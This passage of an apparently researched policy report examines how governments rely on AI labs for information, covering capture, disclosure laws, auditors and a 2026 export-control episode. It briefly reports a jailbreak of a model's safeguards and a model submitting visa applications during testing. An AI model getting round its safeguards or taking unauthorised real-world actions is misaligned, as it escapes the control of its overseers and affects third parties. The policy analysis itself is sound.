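| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
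| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were good on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date figure. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised it to perhaps $19 billion, still far below actual revenue. Forecasters who expected transformative AI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later.

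The forecasting error on hacking is the most instructive for officials, because some forecasters made it by distrusting the labs. They expected labs to avoid reporting a high score because it would bring more scrutiny, but the labs reported it. Others failed to extend the trend in the published scores, which an official could easily have done without help from anyone at a lab.

Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Some forecasters had again assumed that the company would play down the danger, but the larger error was to underestimate how much models could help a novice. Biosecurity experts made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in early 2025 AI had crossed a threshold in biology that most of them had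 expected it to cross after 2030. However, OpenAI's rating is its own judgement, so on that question the forecasters were predicting what an insider would say.

Almost no forecasts about the larger risks can be scored yet. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to how likely people thought a catastrophe was, so an official cannot use the record to choose between a lab scientist who puts the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent and an economist who puts it near zero. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

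The record on diffusion, or how quickly people and firms adopt AI, is mixed. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than even these forecasters expected, but revenue doesn't measure how much work AI does. Bazir reports that the expert panel expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours by 2030, a forecast that can't be checked for years.

Insiders' most alarming forecasts are about jobs, where there is the least evidence of whether they are right. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a window that closes in 2030. The panel's experts noted that people with a year's experience or less already made up only 7 per cent of new hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15 per cent in 2023. They expected the share to stay about there until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10 per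 cent. Some panellists blamed AI for the fall and others blamed the wider economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) records forecasts by economists, industry staff and the public for the economy as a whole, so it will eventually be possible to compare their accuracy.

None of these projects has published what officials believed. We can therefore say that labs' leaders have been better guides to the pace of AI than most of the alternatives, but not that officials followed them or that anyone who did ended up with a false picture. The clearest case of a lab's account going wrong in 2026 was the Anthropic risk report that METR criticised, which understated the pace.

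### What would prove capture

Officials can believe only true things about AI and still make policy for the industry's benefit. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleague David Moss wanted a stricter way to show when such capture has happened. They start from cases like the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, after which a newspaper columnist called the agency in charge of drilling a rubber stamp for BP and a striking example of capture. He may have been right, but agencies also fail because they are short of staff or because Congress gave them contradictory jobs.

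Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in Wallach's review of their book). In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, they object that generations of researchers had mainly shown that agencies' decisions were correlated with what industry wanted. That correlation doesn't establish capture, since an agency and an industry can agree because both are right.

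Under Carpenter's standard, an accuser must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry, using an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it. Suppose a law requires yearly tests of frontier models and the agency settles for one test every three years. A lab's emails asking for three years would show intent and action. An earlier draft that said "yearly" would be evidence that the emails caused the change. Without that draft, the agency could answer that it had always planned on three years because it had only six testers.

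Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to infer it from laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. He also treats capture as a matter of degree. In weak cases, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should.

His method is hard to use on American AI policy because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI that policy could depart from. The EU has such a law, the AI Act, so an observer can compare it with the companies' requests and the successive drafts of the code of practice. That episode comes closest to passing the test, although the final code partly reversed the change.

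Carpenter's definition requires intent, which excludes most of what Kwak called cultural capture, where neither the official nor the executive need be trying to do anything improper. Wei and colleagues' broader definition has no separate requirement of intent, so a government that adopted a lab's assumptions over friendly dinners could count as captured under their definition but not under Carpenter's.

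### Interviews, news stories and federal rules

Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with experts, from January and February 2024, are good evidence that the industry was acting to influence policy. Experts named agenda-setting (shaping which problems officials think about) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, information management (such as withholding facts) in nine, and influence through the status of AI executives in seven.

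The experts often described agenda-setting in specific terms. They said companies told officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or published their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for rules. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue "in the technical weeds". He compared it to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can produce more of them. Others said companies often support regulation much more in public than in private.

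Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the counts show which mechanisms people recognized from a list, not how much effect each one had. Only two of the 17 interviews were with people who had worked in Congress, where they could have experienced the influence themselves.

Most of the experts saw plenty of influence but no capture, which is understandable because in early 2024 there was hardly any American policy on general-purpose AI to capture. They also named 14 different goals for regulating the technology. Preventing harm came up in fifteen interviews, far more than any other goal. People who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy goes against it. One economist dismissed the idea that companies wanted rules to keep out competitors, since the cost of training a frontier model already kept them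 out.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the industry's methods more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. The two most common groups were "narrative capture", mostly claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and what they call elusion of law, meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

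This shows that the claims were common in coverage of those events, but not much more. A company that says a rule will slow innovation is lobbying, but it may sometimes be right. Elusion of law is a different kind of misconduct, since a lab doesn't change what officials believe by breaking copyright law. Articles about a political fight will also naturally quote the companies involved. The study would be more informative to officials if it had also counted opposing claims, such as that AI is dangerous and needs strict rules, and compared how each side fared. At the first of the four events, negotiators agreed to some rules for general-purpose models despite strong industry opposition.

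In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers say they cannot draw a causal relationship between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though they think one hints at the other. By Carpenter's standard, they have found action and perhaps intent. A later development supports their case. In October 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had earlier spoken of simplifying rules, openly called for deregulation. The companies had asked for this, but several European governments also wanted it for their own reasons.

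Studies of ordinary rulemaking can trace influence further, because agencies publish both the comments and the finished rules. Tran and colleagues summarise Love's recent analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They were especially likely to cite and then reject comments from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies cite such groups to protect themselves in court while keeping their own policy.

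That weakens any inference from attention to influence, including the finding that a company gets more discussion when its grantees have also commented. If an agency cites 30 of a lab's comments, about 20 will have changed nothing in the rule. But the other ten will have changed something, and a few changes in the right clauses may be all the lab wanted. Love's figures also leave out anything a company achieved before the agency published its proposal, when Wagner and colleagues found that most of the contact took place.

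Other research on rulemaking is mixed. Early studies found little sign that business had more influence than anyone else, but later ones by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that it did. Large computer analyses have found weak links at best between what commenters request and what rules contain. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Those are the comments a lab can most easily supply, but a good regulator should value them.

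Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks history already provides enough evidence. He argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then laws written for that technology alone, and that these laws end up protecting the largest companies because regulators have to ask them how the technology works. He would rely on older general law, such as liability for harm, which judges apply case by case. Courts need less advance knowledge than regulators do, and they hear from both sides. But they normally act after someone has been hurt, which works poorly for the harms that the labs say worry them most.

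### The order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government shut down one of Anthropic's best products, which a government under the influence of the leading labs would not be expected to do.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. It also launched Mythos 5 for a limited group of users. Amazon researchers testing Fable found what they described as a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier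 models worried him, not only Anthropic's.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access without the government's approval, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. The company could not tell which of its users were American, so by 10 p.m. it had taken the models away from everyone.

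Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The restriction came ten days after an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it the licensing regime the order had rejected, with less process than the voluntary framework.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a restricted group, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Paubox reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre stress-tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the models returned.

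The order is strong evidence that Washington does not simply do what the leading labs want. It followed an earlier clash, in February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company.

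### Which insiders the officials heard

Officials still relied on industry sources for their view of Fable. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, ran Anthropic's models in its own data centres, and builds its own models. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks described the source of the warning as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Nobody has published the names of the other five companies, so it isn't possible to say whether any of them competed with Anthropic or what they told officials.

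Amazon's warning deserved serious weight by Calvert's reasoning about advice against interest, because a company rarely harms an investment of that size on a whim. Whether Jassy expected the controls is unknown. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

Whether the warning gave officials a true picture is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter did not specify the security concern. The company argued that the technique was narrow and that people could get the same results from other public models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask an AI. But Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so she was not fully independent. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and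 Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic said that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both tested Fable before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all the safeguards. Amazon's narrower finding could still be true.

The government also has a case. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic's models were covered. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and that a pause would have avoided the affair. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources saying the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order.

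The government's later approval doesn't settle who was right. If the new safeguards mattered, officials had found a real weakness. But if they mainly blocked harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution", as Anthropic said, officials had relied on the word of one well-placed company to cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The published accounts of those two days mention the government's own testers only afterwards, when they checked the repair.

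The warning was so alarming because Anthropic had been telling officials since April that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Amodei had also argued that government should have the power to block a model. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that some observers blamed the company's own publicity for the result. Officials believed Anthropic about the danger but not about the safeguards. That is a defensible way for an official who cannot check either claim to treat a source with a stake in the outcome, because a lab has more reason to exaggerate its product's safety the day after launch than at almost any other time.

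The phone calls may not have been decisive. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people blame that dispute for the order and others blame the quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the quarrel.

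The June order does not meet Carpenter's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that the companies that called wanted the models withdrawn or that withdrawal served their interests. But it does resemble Trump's postponement of the executive order three weeks earlier, after he spoke to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks. Both times the government changed course within about a day of hearing from a few people with a large stake in AI, first towards lighter rules and then towards much harsher ones. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called that month of policy a blur of zigs and zags.

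Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires regulation to lean the same way consistently or repeatedly, and in this affair it did not. But dependence on a few sources can do a different kind of damage. If an official has no independent view of a model, her policy depends on who reached her last, and she can err in either direction. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the affair but said it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

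A rival hoping to profit from Anthropic's trouble would also have been disappointed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

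## Ways for governments to get better information

Each remedy for dependence on insiders fixes a particular problem and may do nothing for the others. A law that makes a lab publish its test results is little use to an official who already shares the lab's view of what they mean. When officials forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, calls from more companies would not have helped them much. A colleague who could try Amazon's technique on the model that afternoon, or someone whose job was to argue the other side, might have helped.

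### Making labs disclose

Governments can require labs to disclose information they would otherwise withhold. Voluntary disclosure has not steadily increased. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how open they are, found that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and rated several companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models.

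The US states of California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require some disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

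Such laws make a lab's silence easier to interpret. A developer in California may black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. In the earlier test-score example, when the chance that a lab had nothing to report fell from one in four to one in a hundred, labs could hide only scores below 9 instead of all scores below 33.

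Outsiders can't yet tell what SB 53 has achieved, because labs file their incident reports and quarterly risk summaries confidentially. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027. Penalties are a weak point. New York's fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a lab with a very embarrassing result might rather pay the fine than disclose it.

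Labs can also capture a disclosure law early by proposing the template that every developer will have to follow. Anthropic has published one in which a developer describes how it plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, names a responsible officer and keeps old versions of the plan for at least five years. These requirements are sensible, and they are easiest to meet for a company that already does these things. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, criticizes the state laws for requiring developers to publish a safety framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate. It proposes that the government set minimum standards that no later revision could lower.

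In October 2026 the same campaign group proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The August blueprint shows how this could work, borrowing from the reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each lab would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated its research. The rule would apply only to companies that had started training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

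The blueprint prioritizes figures that someone else could audit, such as the share of computing power used by AI working autonomously and the share of that AI's output that a person examines. It treats estimates by the lab's own staff only as a supplement, which seems right given how little weight METR could put on Anthropic's staff polls. Suppose a lab's AI agents produce 1,000 pieces of research code in March, of which people check 200, and 2,000 in June, of which people check 40. An official could see that the share checked had fallen from one in five to one in fifty without learning any trade secrets.

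The lab would still decide what counted as a material change until an examiner disagreed. Officials should also know who is making the proposal. Former congressman Brad Carson helped start both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic. The rules would bind Anthropic too, and Carson may well have wanted them anyway, but a similar proposal from Anthropic would not be wholly independent support for this one.

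Other proposals use agencies that already police companies' statements. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose using securities law, which requires companies to tell investors about anything material. Anthropic has already announced in a share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. But because securities law protects investors, it covers dangers to other people only if those dangers could also cost the company money.

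### Auditors, and who pays them

Disclosure gives officials only the lab's own account, but an auditor can check whether that account is true. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The federal arrangement is quicker and looser. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal monitoring, safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight.

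A task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is now working out the details. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents. It first acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Unusually, a government department may have had its own record of what a lab's model had done.

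Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how audits can fail. One of his vice-chairs, Scott Kupor, came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that lobbies for lighter rules. The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and write its own minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January, so auditors may be hired before those standards exist. The audits have no completion deadline, and the whole arrangement is voluntary.

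The company chooses its auditor and normally pays the bill. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could hire a firm to audit controls that the firm had helped design, another could pay for a thorough review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but anyone can check her point by reading the accord.

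An experiment with Indian factories gives better evidence on how payment affects auditors than anything in AI. Plants in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the regulator assigned auditors at random to some of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much payment alone mattered. It is also easier to measure pollution than to judge whether an AI model would misbehave when unobserved.

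The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would treat AI auditors much the same way. Labs would pay into a fund that the regulator runs. Auditors would rotate, face limits on taking jobs at the labs, and earn no more than a set share of their revenue from any one lab. The field is small. If the cap were 20 per cent, every auditor would need at least five paying labs, and only six companies signed the accord.

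The blueprint accepts that no healthy market for such auditors exists, so the government would do all the examining at first, and perhaps permanently. If private auditors became good enough, each lab would choose one for each kind of risk and the regulator would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. Even then, only the government would decide whether a lab's safety framework was adequate.

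Auditors also need a public standard. When the administration kept its testing framework secret in August, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI with banking, where outside auditors know how the rules define a violation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). An official who receives a clean audit under a secret standard learns that the lab passed, but not what it had to do to pass.

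### Expertise inside government

Governments need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a weak one. Congress lost much of that ability when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, and government testing bodies have only part of what they need. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations, which aim, among other things, to increase government capacity.

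Most people with the right skills have worked at a lab, so the government's hiring terms matter a lot. Suppose a researcher joins a testing agency while holding $2 million of her old employer's shares. A 10 per cent fall in their value would cost her $200,000, perhaps a year's government salary. The agency can make her sell the shares, keep her away from her former employer's files for two years and stop her from returning to the company as soon as she leaves government. But each condition gives good candidates another reason to stay at their lab, unless the pay improves. The blueprint suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of America's national laboratories.

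Exceptions weaken conflict-of-interest rules. American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but the government can waive the rule, as it did for David Sacks.

Even well-paid examiners can come to identify with the lab they oversee. The blueprint calls for a standing team to oversee each developer's safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found them too deferential to the banks and too keen on consensus among themselves. Governments that copy the Fed's model for AI should therefore move examiners on before they start to see the lab's engineers as colleagues.

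### Paying someone to disagree

Experts hired from one small field may bring its assumptions with them, even if the agency carefully manages conflicts of interest from their shares. As a partial remedy, law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed in *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011) that someone in or alongside an agency should have the job of criticising what it does. This contrarian would have some independence from the agency's leaders and could persuade them, but could not make decisions.

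The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could have an independent critic who reads its files and publishes, once a year, the strongest case that the centre has misjudged a lab. The US Internal Revenue Service has a similar role, the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose reports to Congress the agency's head cannot edit. The advocate may not have worked for the agency in the two years before appointment and must agree not to work there for five years after leaving.

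An agency that appoints a contrarian can weaken the role by cutting its budget, choosing someone agreeable or getting used to the objections, as Hirschman observed with officials who doubted the Vietnam War. The contrarian probably needs a right to written replies, so that the objections are harder to ignore.

In *Harnessing Industry Influence*, Tai argues that agencies should let companies lobby but start from a position further from what the companies want. Most reformers want to shield agencies from industry, but Tai objects that companies produce costly information because they hope to change the result, so an agency that shuts them out learns less. Suppose a 30-day review of new models would serve the public best, and lobbying usually takes 20 days off whatever an agency proposes. An agency that proposes 30 days would end up with 10, while one that proposes 50 would end up with 30, and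 the labs would have had to explain in the process what each day of testing is for.

The president can choose the starting position by appointing sceptical officials. Congress can choose it by writing a "hammer" into a law, a strict default that applies if the agency misses a deadline. Tai's examples are the Commodity Futures Trading Commission under Gary Gensler, two contrasting episodes at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a 1984 law on hazardous waste that used hammers. He argues that in these cases a tougher starting position led industry to provide more information and led to a final policy further from what industry wanted. Three cases that he chose himself can't show how often this works, and he concedes that an industry may also influence whoever picks the starting position.

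Wagner (2016), in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, agrees that companies hold valuable information but doubts that pressure will bring out the useful part. Much of what they submit is unreliable without being false, and the agency bears the expense of checking it. Companies' estimates of what a rule will cost have typically been about twice the true figure. Forecasts of the cost of a 1974 limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride exceeded $1 billion, but the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Tai and Wagner interpret some of the same evidence differently. The official explanation of one financial rule tripled in length after industry had more chances to comment, and Wagner replies that a longer document is not necessarily better informed.

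She also points out that a company facing a harsh proposal can bypass the agency and go to Congress, the president or the courts. This is roughly what happened in May 2026. On Tai's theory, the 90-day review in the draft executive order was a good opening position, but after a few calls with Trump, the final order set 30 days. Nobody has published anything officials may have learned from this about how long a proper test takes. A hammer in a statute would be harder to remove through calls to the president, since only Congress could change it.

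### Committees, witnesses and scientific panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the American government to be "fairly balanced" in the views their members represent and to open most of their meetings to the public. The act does not cover Congress, so it did not apply to Senator Schumer's forums. It also exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials, as the Super Intelligence Force appears to be.

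Courts have done little to enforce the balance requirement. When consumer advocates challenged the membership of a food-safety committee in 1989, one of the three appeal judges thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought courts had no standard for deciding, and only the third sided with the challengers. Agencies have also found ways round the rules. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some were appointing experts as "representatives" of a field when they wanted the experts' own judgement. Representatives do not go through the conflict-of-interest checks that apply to other members. An AI agency could likewise fill half a committee with academics and call it balanced without checking who funds their laboratories.

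Funding disclosure rules would help governments identify sources that only look independent, but the existing rules cover the wrong funding. The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to list federal grants and payments from foreign governments that relate to the hearing. A think-tank scholar testifying about AI must declare a grant from the Commerce Department but not one from OpenAI. In 2013 the US workplace safety agency asked people commenting on a rule about silica dust to disclose who had funded their research. The request was voluntary, but a group of Republican senators still objected that it could discourage comments.

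Declaring a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average instead of about $20, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough, and their estimates were worse than those of volunteers who had no warning. An official who learns that a lab funds a charity should therefore put the same question to someone the lab does not fund.

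Scientific panels give officials a summary that no single company wrote. The best-known panel on AI produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute, including an advisory panel that governments nominate. The report helps officials distinguish what the labs keep secret from what scientists don't yet know. The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member panel, with no more than two members from any one country or employer.

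An expert panel cannot summarise evidence that labs have not released. Lab staff were among the reviewers of the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Their review can correct errors, but it also gives companies an early look at the criticism. Bengio also has strong opinions about the labs. A yearly report is too slow for this subject, so the panel published two short updates in late 2025.

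### Ten briefings

An official can use some of these ideas tomorrow, without waiting for a law. Suppose a minister wants to know what percentage of an office job AI could do in three years' time, and her adviser has ten briefings to fill. Insiders err as in the earlier example, sharing a bias of 5 points. Outsiders have no shared bias but know less, so their individual errors are twice as large. They also read the same newspapers, so their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The shared-error formula then gives these expected squared errors:

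| Whom she hears | If she weights the two groups as well as possible | If all ten count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 89 | 89 |
| Five insiders, five outsiders | 57 | 59 |
| Three insiders, seven outsiders | 55 | 70 |
| One insider, nine outsiders | 60 | 95 |
| Ten outsiders | 112 | 112 |

When an adviser consults ten people and weights their views well, anything from two to five insiders works about equally well. Choosing three leaves room for seven outsiders who each bring a different kind of knowledge, but the three insiders should together get 56 per cent of the weight. Weighting all ten people equally gives noticeably worse results, because it treats weak sources as equal to strong ones. With equal weights, one insider and nine outsiders do worse than ten insiders. An adviser who can't judge the weights is safer with five of each.

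She picks three insiders and, after each briefing, writes down what that person could not have known.

| Source | Best evidence | Could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at one lab | What its unreleased model does | Whether employers will trust it |
| Engineer at a rival lab | Where its own tests contradict the first lab | Faults that both labs have missed |
| Researcher who left a lab last year | Which safeguards staff skipped | The current models |
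| Independent evaluator | Its own measurements | What labs declined to show |
| Government tester | Results of tests that officials chose | Models that labs did not submit |
| Start-up using open-weight models | What cheap models can already do | How far ahead the closed labs are |
| Forecaster with a scored record | How often similar forecasts fail | Unpublished results |
| Labour economist | Hiring and hours up to last quarter | What the next model will do |
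| Office manager | Which tasks staff really hand over | Whether other offices are similar |
| Appointed contrarian | The best case against the other nine | Any new facts |

The former researcher counts as an insider, because people who leave labs tend to keep the labs' expectations about AI. She can also use the second column to decide whom to trust on each subject. She should trust the office manager over the engineer on what staff do with the software, and the engineer over the manager on next year's model.

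Finally, she asks all ten to make the same forecast for a set date, such as what percentage of letters to the tax office AI will answer without human help by 31 December 2027. Suppose the engineer says 70, the economist says 30 and the answer turns out to be 45. One error each wouldn't show that either is biased. But if an insider's individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, asking him 16 unrelated questions would reduce the uncertainty about his average error to 2.5 points, enough to detect a bias of 5. The questions need to be unrelated because his answers to 16 questions about how fast language models improve could all be wrong for the same reason. In a few years her successor would have an estimate of how far each lab's advice leans and in which direction, which nobody has yet measured for any lab.

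If lab staff knew about the file, they might be more careful with their figures or refuse to give any, and a refusal is also worth recording.

### What better information costs

Giving both sides equal weight can mislead as badly as bias when one side has most of the evidence. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of a sample of American newspaper articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists had largely agreed that the cause was human. An AI committee would make the same mistake if it seated one person who thinks the models can't reason for every engineer who had watched one do so, or if it seated a lab's critic and its lobbyist and took the midpoint on a question that a test could settle.

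Confidential filings can be stolen. Under the disclosure proposal, a single federal office would hold quarterly reports on how each leading lab automates its research, which any rival or foreign intelligence service would want. METR, which has far less to protect, had two security incidents in three months. An agency can reduce the risk by collecting measurements instead of methods and by reading the most sensitive material at the lab, although the lab then controls the conditions of access.

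Delay is the drawback that officials feel most. Ten briefings take perhaps two weeks, and METR's November assessment took eleven weeks. On Friday 12 June, the government went from persuasion to an export-control order in a single day. It had no time for ten briefings, but it could have phoned three people from a list of ten prepared in advance, with a note on what each person can't know.
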